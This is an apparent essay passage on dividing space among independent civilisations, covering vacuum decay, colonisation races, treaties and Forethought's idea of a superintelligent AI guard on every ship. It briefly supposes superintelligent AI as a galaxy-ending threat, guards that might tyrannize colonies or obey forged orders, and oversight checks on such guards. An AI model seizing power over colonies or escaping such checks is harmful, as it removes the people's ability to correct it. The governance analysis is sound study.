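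An enclave is safer with several rival guarantors than with one, though they may not prevent an attack. The great powers of Europe promised in 1839 to respect Belgium's neutrality. Germany invaded anyway in 1914, Britain went to war partly because of that promise, and Belgium recovered its independence after four years of occupation. An enclave can improve its chances by arming enough to hold out until help arrives, which takes a much smaller army than winning alone. But if only one power has superintelligent AI, no rival can guarantee the enclave's safety against it.

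Finally, an enclave can try to be worth less to its neighbours than the resources they would need to take it. This defence takes the fewest resources, and it has worked for the people of North Sentinel Island. But the enclave has to stay poor in whatever its neighbours want, and they may come to want something new. The resources needed for an attack can also fall. A territory worth 2 units of resources is safe while taking it uses 3, but not once the neighbour can send machines that take it using 1.

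An enclave with something valuable can threaten to destroy it if anyone invades. During the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up its Alpine railway tunnels, which carried goods between Germany and Italy. Such a threat is more credible than many others because the defenders would lose the tunnels to the invader anyway. But it can deter only an invader who wants the tunnels intact, so it would not deter an AI that wanted the mountains for raw material.

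## Harms that spread through all reachable space

An attacker who wants to conquer a distant territory has to arrive in strength and then hold it. Destroying the territory can take much less. If a harm spreads by itself, somebody only has to start it, and people who could hold off any fleet may have no defence against it.

Nothing travels faster than light, so an action in one territory cannot affect another until light has had time to travel between them. The places and moments that the action could affect make up its future light cone. For example, if somebody on Earth sets off a flash on New Year's Day 2100, the light reaches a colony ten light-years away in 2110, and nothing else done on Earth that day can affect the colony sooner. The colony also sees Earth as it was ten years earlier, so a harm that travels at the speed of light arrives together with the news of it.

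Most harms weaken with distance. Radiation from an exploding star, for example, spreads over an ever larger sphere, so a colony ten times as far away receives a hundredth of the dose. But a harm that renews itself as it spreads stays at full strength, so its spillover rate is 1 at every distance. Territories inside one another's light cones can therefore all suffer the same harm, even if none could ever conquer another.

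### Disasters that cross the stars

Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) disputes the common expectation that humanity will become safer as it spreads through space. A few conceivable disasters could cross a whole galaxy, and each new settlement is another place where one might start. Settling other planets does protect humanity from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war on Earth, and settling many stars protects it from a supernova.

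Stone guessed how likely each danger is to be real, and how likely it would be to end a civilisation that spans the galaxy if somebody set it off. Four of his ten entries are:

| Danger | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

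He also suspects that scientists have thought of fewer than half of the dangers of this kind.

A self-replicating machine could land on an asteroid, build two copies of itself and send each to another star. If every copy did the same, the 37th generation would outnumber the Milky Way's stars, assuming there are 100 billion. The machines' makers could program them to destroy any inhabited planet they found. But the machines would travel more slowly than light, so defenders could see them coming and shoot at them, much as Millidge's galaxies deal with projectiles. Stone replies that the machines could study the defences and redesign themselves, though he says most people he has talked to think defenders would have the advantage.

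Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might form when extreme pressure breaks protons and neutrons into quarks. If it is more stable than ordinary matter, a droplet could convert whatever it touched into strange matter. A droplet that hit the Earth would convert the planet and scatter more droplets into space. Stone thinks an advanced civilisation could probably learn to repel the droplets. Collisions between neutron stars may also produce droplets, and have been happening for billions of years. Yet the stars and planets astronomers see still consist of ordinary matter, so natural droplets are presumably rare or harmless.

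### How empty space could decay

Vacuum decay would be the hardest of these disasters to survive. In modern physics, fields fill all of space, and a vacuum is a state in which they have settled at a low energy. One of them, the Higgs field, gives particles such as electrons their mass. Scientific American's *The Quantum Bubble That Could Destroy the Universe* compares its present setting to a ball at the bottom of a valley. There may be a deeper valley beyond the next ridge. If so, we live in a "false vacuum", which physicists call metastable because it would survive small disturbances but not a large enough one.

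The change would begin in a tiny bubble. Creating the bubble's wall takes energy σ per unit of area, while the new vacuum inside releases energy ε per unit of volume, so a bubble of radius r takes a net energy of 4πr²σ − (4/3)πr³ε. This amount rises until r reaches 2σ/ε and then falls. A bubble smaller than that therefore shrinks and disappears, while a larger one keeps growing, as bubbles in a fizzy drink do.

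A bubble could also appear without any trigger, because quantum mechanics occasionally lets a field "tunnel" through a barrier it lacks the energy to cross. Physicists calculate that this would probably take vastly longer than the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang.

Once a bubble was large enough, the energy it released would push its wall outwards at nearly the speed of light, so people would get almost no warning. Inside, electrons would be so much heavier that atoms could not exist. The physicists Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia calculated in 1980 that the interior would probably collapse, which leaves little hope that a new form of life could develop there.

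### Whether anyone could trigger it

Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts for *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They identified 105 researchers who had published on vacuum decay or related subjects, and 20 replied, anonymously and without seeing one another's answers.

The researchers first asked how likely it is that our vacuum is metastable. The mean answer was 45.6%, but it hides three camps:

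- Seven people answered between 70% and 95%, mostly because the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, predicts metastability when physicists put in today's measurements.
- Seven answered between 0% and 10%, many of them because they expect the Standard Model to fail at the extremely high energies that matter here.
- Six answered 50%, often to say that nobody can know.

The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven people said there was no chance, while five put it at 90% or more. Stone and colleagues report a mean of 18.8%, which doesn't fit the individual answers they describe. Five answers of at least 90%, one of 50% and one of 10% add up to at least 510, so the mean of 20 answers can't be below 25.5%. A mean is also a poor summary of answers split between zero and near certainty.

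Some who answered zero argued that nature would already have triggered the decay if it were possible, either in the heat of the early universe or in the billions of years since. Those who answered 90% or more thought that a determined civilisation would eventually do anything physics allows.

The twenty volunteers are not a representative sample of physicists. Some physicists who declined to take part feared that journalists would take the results as a warning about today's particle colliders. Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some respondents to give lower estimates.

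*Destroying the universe* (2026) examines the possible triggers of vacuum decay in detail. It puts the chance that we live in a false vacuum at about 90%, but considers triggering its decay probably impossible, even for a civilisation with a galaxy's resources. Lack of energy isn't the obstacle, since starting a bubble in the Higgs field would take less than a kilojoule, which is less than it takes to warm a cup of tea by one degree.

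The difficulty is in arranging the energy, because a very large number of Higgs particles would have to converge on one point as a single spherical wave. A collision between two particles almost never produces so many. Colliding many particles at once produces a fireball instead of an orderly wave, and a fireball is very unlikely to cause decay at any temperature. To make the wave, engineers would have to prepare each incoming pair of particles in a quantum state spread over a whole sphere, and preparing even one such pair seems far beyond any known method.

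A tiny black hole might help a bubble to form, as a scratch in a glass helps bubbles form in a fizzy drink. Physicists disagree about whether this would work, and *Destroying the universe* puts the probability that it wouldn't at 80%. Making such a black hole would probably require collisions at the Planck energy, where the quantum effects of gravity become strong. With existing methods, the accelerator would be almost as long as the radius of the Milky Way. But Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that an advanced civilisation might fit such a collider inside the Oort cloud, the shell of comets around its own planetary system. Even then, the particles are such small targets that they would nearly always miss each other.

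The argument that nature would already have triggered the decay is strong for ordinary collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have hit the Earth with about 50 times the energy of collisions in the Large Hadron Collider, so the next few generations of colliders should be safe. But many particles have almost certainly never converged in nature the way engineers might try to make them, so we can infer little from this evidence about the risk from a civilisation that can control particles far better than we can.

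Triggering vacuum decay is probably impossible, but the remaining risk is still large. The author estimates a 25% chance that some civilisation could do it, with roughly 10% coming from the Higgs field and 16% from quantum gravity, which nobody understands well. Multiplying the two mean values in the survey gives only about 9%.

### How small risks add up

Suppose people settle 10¹¹ star systems, about as many as the Milky Way has stars, and each has a 10⁻¹² chance per century of starting a disaster that nobody can stop. A single system would take 100 trillion years on average to start one, but all of them together would start one every thousand years on average. The chance that none begins in a given century is (1 − 10⁻¹²) to the power of 10¹¹, or about 90%. Over a thousand years it is 37%, and over a million years it is practically zero.

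A disaster that travelled at the speed of light would still need up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Many generations would therefore live and die normally after it began, with no way of knowing that it was coming.

Safety from such a disaster is an extreme case of a shared good. If one system gave up all dangerous research, it would lose everything it might have learned but reduce the galaxy's risk by only one part in 100 billion. Independent governments would therefore have little reason to be careful, and partition creates more such governments. Stone thinks the most likely motive for a deliberate attack is a wish to end terrible suffering elsewhere, so a territory that allows torture might endanger its neighbours as well as distress them.

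The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | No disaster in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system has an independent risk of 10⁻¹² per century | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| The same, but guards stop 99.9% of attempts | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| The same at first, but the risk halves every century | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| A 10% chance that the disaster is possible, with a risk of 10⁻¹¹ per system if it is | 94% | 90% | 90% |
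| The disaster is impossible | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Stone argues that any risk above zero becomes nearly certain if people wait long enough. This is true if the risk stays constant, but if it halves every century, the expected number of disasters never exceeds 0.2.

All systems also share the same physics, so if vacuum decay can be triggered in one, it can be triggered in any of them. In the fourth row, each system's average risk is still 10⁻¹², but the chance of survival levels off at 90% because there is a 90% chance that nobody can trigger vacuum decay at all. Settling more systems therefore matters much less than it would if their risks were independent.

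Systems might also make similar decisions. If they all relied on copies of one AI to decide which experiments to allow, they would make far fewer than 10¹¹ independent choices. This would help if the AI was careful, but if it wrongly judged an experiment safe, it would probably approve that experiment everywhere.

Guards that stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts would make survival over a million years as likely as survival over a thousand years without guards. But they would have to be present in nearly every system, including those founded by people who left to escape outside control.

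### Burning what the settlers came for

Groups can also destroy part of the universe by racing to divide it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who land at a star, build up resources and then launch ships to other stars. In his model, nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it. The colonies are independent and have different values.

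Suppose one colony launches a million slow ships, and a rival spends the same resources on 1,000 fast ships. If one in a thousand of each survives, the first colony founds 1,000 new colonies and the rival founds only one. But the rival's new colony is closer to the frontier and has more empty stars ahead of it.

Hanson showed that at the very front of colonization, on average only one of the ships that a colony launches survives to found another. If two survived, settlers could travel slightly faster, lose more ships and still maintain their numbers, so those who did would pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore ends up with settlers who spend everything on speed, whatever the first settlers wanted.

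Near the speed of light, a small gain in speed takes a great deal of energy. A ship at 99.9% of the speed of light has 3.5 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram as one at 99%.

A simple contest shows how much a race could waste. Suppose the reachable stars are worth 100 and each group's share of them equals its share of total spending on speed. With two groups, each does best to spend 25, so together they use up half the value of the prize. With ten groups, each spends 9, for a total of 90. If the ten agreed on equal shares before leaving, each would net 10 instead of 1.

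In Hanson's own model, few colonists stay far behind the frontier, and they leave large amounts of resources untouched, so latecomers could still find plenty. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* points out that Hanson assumed many short journeys, which gives selection many generations to work. Crossing between galaxies in a few long journeys takes fewer generations, so the pressure to spend everything on speed could be weaker. A group that wants a good society could also race first and build it later, though it would have to keep its aims in the meantime.

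In a later essay, Hanson (2008) argued that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. An agreement on shares would have to come before the race, because nobody can call back a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light.

### The cosmological horizon

Without rivals, settlers could wait far longer than a thousand years before leaving. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Waiting 100 million years would lose about 2%, and a billion years about 20%.

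The longer people wait to set out, the fewer galaxies they can reach, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Light that leaves the Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, a limit called the cosmological horizon. Ord estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie inside it. Other writers give 4 billion, perhaps because small, faint galaxies are hard to count.

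The cosmic event horizon provides the only complete separation that known physics allows. Settlers who travel more than about 8.2 billion light-years, halfway to the horizon, can never return or send a message back.

The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated how many messages distant settlers could exchange with home. The limit is set by the distance to the horizon, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years. A ship travelling at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of this distance to cover a distance R, and each one-way message afterwards uses up R. Settlers can therefore exchange n one-way messages with home if R/v + nR is no more than 16.6 billion light-years.

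Settlers who travel at nearly the speed of light can get even one message home only if R is at most half the budget. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so settlers can never get a message home from seven eighths of the places they eventually reach. Even settlers in nearby galaxies could exchange only a limited number of messages with the Milky Way before contact ended for good. The limit is about 2,770 messages for a galaxy six million light-years away and about 70 for a supercluster 230 million light-years away. Groups that wanted a treaty would have to negotiate and update it within those limits.

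Gravity keeps some galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, which also includes Andromeda and about 50 smaller galaxies. In about 150 billion years, nothing that leaves the Local Group will be able to reach even the nearest neighbouring groups, and other groups will become isolated at around the same time. Groups that are farther apart lose contact sooner, and two that are 9 billion light-years apart today will lose contact in about 10 billion years.

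All these figures assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Recent observations have put this in doubt. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests dark energy is weakening. The survey team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. In June, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the expansion is still speeding up. Three months later, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described new evidence that dark energy is changing. The final results of another large survey also don't quite fit the standard theory, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the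 Cosmos?* (2026).

Slightly weaker dark energy would change the distances but leave a horizon. If it became too weak to keep the expansion accelerating, the horizon would disappear and signals could eventually reach any galaxy, so no separation would be permanent. If the expansion reversed, the groups would end up together again.

### What isolation would end and what it could not undo

Once groups of galaxies are isolated, no war, epidemic, dangerous idea or new vacuum bubble can spread from one to another. The spillover rate is exactly zero, and nobody has to guard the border. Ord suggests that isolation could give each group more freedom to run its own affairs, since its mistakes would no longer endanger the others. A single disaster would also be far less likely to destroy everything.

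Territories within the same group of galaxies would remain exposed to one another. If 10¹¹ systems in the Milky Way each had a 10⁻¹² risk per century of starting such a harm, their chance of surviving a given thousand years would be 37%, even in isolation from other groups. Isolation also comes very late, and to have a 90% chance of lasting until then, those systems would each need a risk below about 10⁻²¹ per century.

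Isolation can't stop a vacuum bubble that is already on its way. Settlers who left long before it started might stay ahead of it, but only if they travelled extremely fast. If they travelled at 99% of the speed of light and left a million years before the bubble started, it would catch them about 99 million years later. They would need a head start of about 170 million years for the expansion of the universe to keep them out of the bubble's reach. In a model in the appendix to *Destroying the universe*, only galaxies at the very edge of the settled region survive.

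Isolation also can't restore resources that settlers burned in the race, or change institutions that they took with them. If a dictator took control of a distant group before it lost contact, its people would be as far beyond outside help as the residents of kh's sealed galaxy. From Earth, a departing galaxy's history would appear to slow and fade without ever getting past the moment when contact ended. Any protections for its people would have to be in place before then.

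## Making common rules for what separation leaves shared

Two countries that share an atmosphere will never be isolated from each other, and even distant galaxies will not be isolated from ours for billions of years. Separate groups therefore have to decide together what to do about harms that cross their borders. They can bargain, sign a treaty, or put an enforcer inside each territory.

### Bargaining over a spillover

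The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that neighbours can often settle a spillover by themselves. If bargaining costs nothing and everybody knows who has the right to do what, people will agree on any change that is worth more to one side than it costs the other.

Suppose a quarter of the harm crosses the border between the cautious group A and the careless group B (s = 0.25 in the earlier example). Each unit of B's activity then harms A by 8 × 0.25 = 2. B doesn't bear that harm, so it chooses 9 units, but A could pay it to do less.

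| B cuts its activity | B loses | A gains |
|---|---|---|
| From 9 to 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| From 8 to 7 | 1.5 | 2 |
| From 7 to 6 | 2.5 | 2 |

B would lose more from a third cut than A would gain, so B's activity should fall from 9 to 7. B then loses 2 and A gains 4, so both would accept any payment from A to B between 2 and 4.

This bargain raises A's welfare only from −16 to −15, after A pays B 3. But suppose B needs A's permission to send any harm across the border. Seven units of activity are worth 38.5 to B and do 14 of harm to A, so B will pay between 14 and 38.5 for permission, and A's welfare will be at least 2. B settles on 7 units either way, as Coase predicted, but A's welfare depends mostly on who had the right to begin with. A group that plans to separate should therefore try to settle who holds that right before it leaves.

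Paying people to stop a harm can encourage them to start one. Under a UN-backed carbon market, some Russian chemical plants could earn credits by destroying a greenhouse gas they made as waste. Their output of the gas then rose to record levels.

### Why bargaining often fails

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat spillovers as bargaining failures and expect them to become more manageable. AI could make it easier to measure harm, detect fraud and write contracts that people can't break, though this would help with some obstacles more than others.

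One obstacle is the number of people involved. Suppose A is really 100 villages that each gain 0.04 from B's cut. Together they could easily pay B, but each village would rather let the others pay. If B instead needs permission from all 100, each village can block the deal. If each demands 1 for its consent, B would have to pay 100 for something worth 38.5. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued in 2000 that large groups can fail to reach a deal even if bargaining is free, because people can choose to stay out of it, and faster negotiators don't remove the reason to do so.

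People also hide what a deal is worth to them. Suppose A knows only that the cut will cost B either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and can make one final offer. If A offers slightly more than 3, B always accepts and A gains about 1. If A offers slightly more than 1, B accepts only if its cost is 1, so A gains about 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. A therefore makes the low offer, and half the time the deal fails even though both sides could have gained from it.

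Once B has taken the money, it can save 2 by secretly going back to 9 units. If A's inspectors catch cheating one time in ten, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter it. Better sensors would help if B allows them.

Some harms are too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose B plans an experiment that is worth 1 to B and has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100, but if B owns only 40, a court can't take more than that. B's expected penalty is 0.4, which is less than the experiment is worth to B, so B goes ahead. Liability also wouldn't deter B from an experiment that could set off vacuum decay, because nobody would survive to sue.

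Goldstein and Salib answer that harms rarely reach everyone everywhere. A car crash is a local harm, and the effects most likely to spread to everybody are benefits such as scientific discoveries. They are right about most harms, but a single harm that did spread everywhere could destroy every territory.

### Whose participation an agreement needs

Groups can also exchange effort for effort, as when two countries each agree to cut their own smoke. Matthew Elliott and Benjamin Golub modeled such agreements. In *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, Golub (2025) explains their model using the mathematics of networks.

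Suppose group X would do up to 2 units of work to get one unit from group Y, and Y would do up to 0.6 units to get one from X. If X does 1 unit and Y does 0.55, X gets a benefit worth 1.1 units of its work for doing 1, and Y gets a benefit worth 0.6 for doing 0.55. Both can gain because 2 × 0.6 is more than 1. If Y would do only 0.4 units for one of X's, the product would be 0.8 and no exchange could benefit both.

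With more groups, Elliott and Golub put all these rates into a table called the benefits matrix and calculate its spectral radius, which measures how strongly benefits feed back around the network. If nobody is contributing yet and the spectral radius is above 1, some agreement would make everyone better off. Further effort becomes less worthwhile as the groups do more, and the spectral radius equals 1 when no group can gain without another losing.

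The members of an agreement can each get something back for their efforts only if benefits flow in a loop. If three towns lie along a river, for example, each town's clean-up helps only the towns downstream. The upper town therefore gains nothing by joining an agreement to clean up. Without it, the middle town has no reason to join either, so there is no agreement.

Suppose there is also a small fishing village at the river's source, whose salmon have to swim past all three towns. Each unit of a town's clean-up is worth 3 units of work to the village and 2 to each town downstream, while a unit of the village's work is worth 0.5 to each town. If the village does 4 units and each town does 1, then after subtracting their own work, the upper town gains 1, the middle town 3, and the lower town and the village 5 each. If any one town dropped out, the others could still make a deal with the village,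 but without the village there is no deal.

Golub calls such a participant essential, even though in his example it gives the others the least. A designer should therefore look for groups that complete a loop as well as for the largest polluters. By the same reasoning, the owners of the inner swarm of solar collectors would be hard to bring into an agreement about sunlight, because the outer swarm has little to offer them.

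Money can replace a missing loop, because the lower town could pay the upper one. The model also shows only that a beneficial agreement exists, not that the groups will reach it. *Strategic formation of collaborative networks* (2021) summarises a result about how to share the work. In a classic solution where each group faces its own price for the public good, the groups that benefit most from the biggest contributors also contribute the most.

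### The Montreal Protocol

The ozone layer protects everyone from ultraviolet light, and no country can keep its own part of it intact. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer wherever people release them. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

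A country could have stayed out of the treaty, kept making CFCs and benefited from everyone else's restraint. The treaty's trade measures made this unattractive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Non-members were exempt if they showed that they followed the treaty's limits.

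Suppose a country saves 3 units by staying out of a treaty but loses 0.1 units in trade for each country that has joined. It does better outside if the treaty has 10 members, but better inside once there are more than 30, and each new member gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Such a treaty needs a large group to start with. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it.

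Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 a fund paid for them to switch to other chemicals. Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the decision binds those who voted against it. A country that objects can leave with a year's notice, but then the trade measures apply to it.

Almost 99% of the controlled chemicals are no longer used, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. The ozone layer recovers slowly because the chemicals last for decades. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that ozone will return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere.

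The size of the ozone hole in a single year is poor evidence of progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranked the 2025 hole over Antarctica as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The US agency NOAA (2026) reported that unusual winds made the next year's hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres. A NASA-linked scientist estimated that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

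Compliance has depended on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since 2012, although every member should have stopped making it by 2010. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

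The treaty also had an unusually easy problem to solve. Companies soon found substitutes for CFCs, and the US government estimated that cutting them would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. In Olson's terms, this made the world a "privileged" group. Cheating did damage slowly enough for others to notice and respond, and countries outside the treaty wanted to trade with those inside it. A self-sufficient galaxy wouldn't need trade, so it would lack that reason to join a treaty, and one forbidden experiment there might kill everyone within reach.

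### A guard on every ship

Forethought's August 2026 essay *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes an alternative for space. The name comes from Nozick's minimal state, which does little more than protect people from violence, theft and breach of contract. Such a state can punish offenders after the fact on Earth, but not across light-years. If someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not know for millions of years, and each would then prefer to strengthen its own defences and let the others send an army.

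Long communication delays make it hard to govern at all. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, as they did between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long. Distance also gives defenders an advantage, which makes punishment harder still because it protects a galaxy full of torturers just as much as a peaceful one.

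Forethought proposes putting an AI guard on every departing ship, an idea it develops from Plan A's supplement. This guard, the nightwatchman, would be superintelligent and always stronger than anyone else in the colony. A slow ship, or one that carried no self-replicating machines, might not need a guard. But the rule would have to be in force before the first ship leaves that could win a race for territory or set off a galactic disaster, since a guard sent later might never catch up or might lose the fight when it arrived.

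The guard would enforce a short universal code:

- Nobody may seize resources that belong to others or waste resources in a race for territory.
- Nobody may do anything that could destroy other civilisations, such as trying to trigger vacuum decay.
- Nobody may create suffering on an astronomical scale.

To enforce the code, the guard would watch the colony's industry and audit how people used computers. The guard would also inspect any new superintelligence and allow it only if it shared the guard's aims or had no power to interfere with them. Settlers could leave for another star only if they took a copy of the guard and obeyed the limits on racing.

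The guard could also enforce contracts for people who wanted it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to fill some of his territory with matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run digital copies of Earl in return. Earl can't tell from Earth what Andy's computers are doing, so if Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A guard in Andromeda could check Andy's computers from the first day. Forethought suggests that guards might also collect taxes to pay for public goods, such as research or defence against aliens.

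Guards would accept changes to the code from "legitimate authorities". If everybody voted for a new prohibition, or scientists found another way to destroy the universe, every guard would receive the update. Forethought leaves open who could vote and expects few scientific surprises, since people will probably have learned most of physics before they leave.

Even if officials counted the votes at the centre of the Milky Way, about 100,000 years would pass between the first vote and the last guard's update. Settlements beyond a certain distance would never receive the update. Each guard would also need a reliable way to recognise genuine orders, because anyone who could forge an order could take control of every colony that received it.

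The guards could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable star and the expansion of the universe had isolated the galaxies from one another. Forethought notes that most people might live after that point, in which case only a small fraction would ever live under surveillance. But the guards could no longer prevent suffering after they switched off. The stars within each galaxy would still be exposed to one another, which is a reason to keep the guards that watch for vacuum decay.

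### Forethought's objections to its own proposal

The proposal could make a bad code permanent. A code that forbids too much and is hard to change could stop moral and social progress everywhere. If it forbids too little or is easy to change, somebody will find a way around it or rewrite it. Forethought wants people to settle the final version only after careful reflection, and thinks that a guard with such a narrow role may come close to the minimum lock-in needed to prevent catastrophe.

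Another danger is that if all the guards are identical, one bug could affect every colony, and each guard is stronger than the people it guards. Using several designs helps, but also makes it more likely that at least one is flawed.

If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs is flawed is almost 10%. A single design is safer if the flaw lets someone trigger vacuum decay, because one failure anywhere destroys everything. But if the flaw makes a guard tyrannize its own colony, ten designs are safer, because a flaw in one would usually affect only a tenth of the colonies. A designer might therefore use one very well tested system to prevent universal disasters and a variety of systems for everything else.

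The guards would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be far below one. A guard at each of 100 billion stars in each of 4 billion galaxies would make 4 × 10²⁰ guards. For the expected number of failures to be 0.01, each guard could have at most a one in 4 × 10²² chance of ever failing.

The third objection is surveillance. A guard would probably have to monitor every large industrial facility, which some people would consider incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought says monitoring could be strict for superweapons and lax for minor matters such as tax evasion, but it wouldn't trust any present government with such powers. Its support depends on people being able to build AI systems that provably enforce the narrow code and do nothing else. If they can't, Forethought would probably oppose the whole idea.

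### How much independence remains

If a guard kept to its code, a territory under it would govern itself but would not be sovereign. The territory could choose its own language, religion, taxes and form of government, and could ban every AI except the guard. It could not defend itself against the guard, refuse an inspection, or send its people to a place without a guard.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. If Forethought's condition holds, the guard can't act at will, so Pettit's objection would apply mainly to whoever can change the code. A territory with a millionth of the votes couldn't stop the rest from voting to ban its religion. To prevent this, the founders could restrict new prohibitions to harms that cross a border.

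The ban on astronomical suffering would fail that test because people suffer inside a territory. The founders would therefore have to write the ban into the code as an explicit exception.

A guard could also face checks of its own. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a peacekeeping AI for Earth that the major powers could amend or retire by consensus. It suggests having one system decide what to do, another check that the decision is within the guard's powers, and a third act. The United States and China could also each build a guard, with the two overseeing each other.

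Such checks make a guard safer but less dependable. Suppose three systems each make mistakes 1% of the time, independently, and must all agree before acting. They would act wrongly about once in a million cases, but would fail to act in about 3% of real emergencies. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for an invasion, which others can still resist, but it would be a terrible one for vacuum decay, which no one could stop once it began.

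A commenter on the peacekeeping proposal pointed out that war is now the last resort when negotiations fail, so a guard that bans war has to provide another way to settle disputes. On Earth, people could fall back on existing property rights. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so whoever writes the guard's rules would also decide who starts with the stronger bargaining position, much as the right to pollute determined how groups A and B fared. Another commenter thought gradual disempowerment could continue under an enforced peace, although states would feel less pressure to compete economically.

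### A looser federation

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future of markets and democracies with many levels of federation, in which the rules get weaker as they cover more territory. Neighbouring planets might share courts and taxes, while distant galaxies would agree only on a few ground rules for dealing with one another. They value democracy partly because voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies without bloodshed. A guard that nobody can challenge lacks this advantage, which Goldstein and Salib think will matter more in the far future, when people will be less certain which policies are good and long-lived dictators could entrench bad ones.

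A federation can correct its mistakes, but it can't stop a distant member before it does harm. Among several remedies, Jordan Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* considers an agreement that no civilisation may own enough resources to start a galactic disaster, and that the others will join together to contain any that does. But a few civilisations that disliked the limit could pool their resources. The limit also might not prevent vacuum decay, since starting a bubble may take great skill but very little energy.

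Stone also discusses a monitoring system that would be part of every civilisation's infrastructure. It would delete everything irrelevant and have no power except to raise an alarm. This would leave territories far more independent than a nightwatchman would, but someone would still have to respond to the alarm. If neighbours are D light-years away and their ships travel at half the speed of light, help arrives 3D years after the alarm. If the forbidden machine takes 300 years to build, only neighbours within 100 light-years can arrive before it is finished, and even they may struggle to defeat its builders.

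Stone thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral conclusions. They would only need to agree that no one should risk destroying the galaxy, and a federation might then be enough. If values keep drifting apart, a federation would be enough only for harms that are slow, local or repairable.

### Waiting before anyone leaves

Settlers could also wait until they know which disasters are possible and whether anyone can build a trustworthy guard. Forethought suggests a delay for both reasons. Its earlier essay, *How to Make the Future Better*, recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary and postponing decisions about space.

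The peacekeeping proposal compares an early division of space to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England trades its claims in Canada for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the governments of 1700 did not represent us and had no idea what they were trading.

Goldstein and Salib object that more of the universe moves out of reach every year, and warn that a long period of reflection before settlement could become illiberal. But by Ord's figures, a million-year delay would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. For someone who values the future in proportion to the number of galaxies, the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than 0.02 percentage points.

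The larger danger of waiting is that everybody would still live around one star. If a civilisation confined to the Solar System had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of being wiped out by some disaster, the risk over a million years would be about 0.1%, five times the share of galaxies lost by waiting that long. Waiting only 1,000 years would reduce both the risk and the loss of galaxies a thousandfold, and might be long enough to settle most of the physics.

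Waiting also needs an enforcer, because a single ship leaving early could start the race. That enforcer could be as powerful as a nightwatchman, and people who wanted to leave might die before it let them go. But it would only have to control one planetary system, where messages take hours and residents could vote to change its rules within their own lifetimes. They could also test a guard there for centuries before sending copies too far away to recall.
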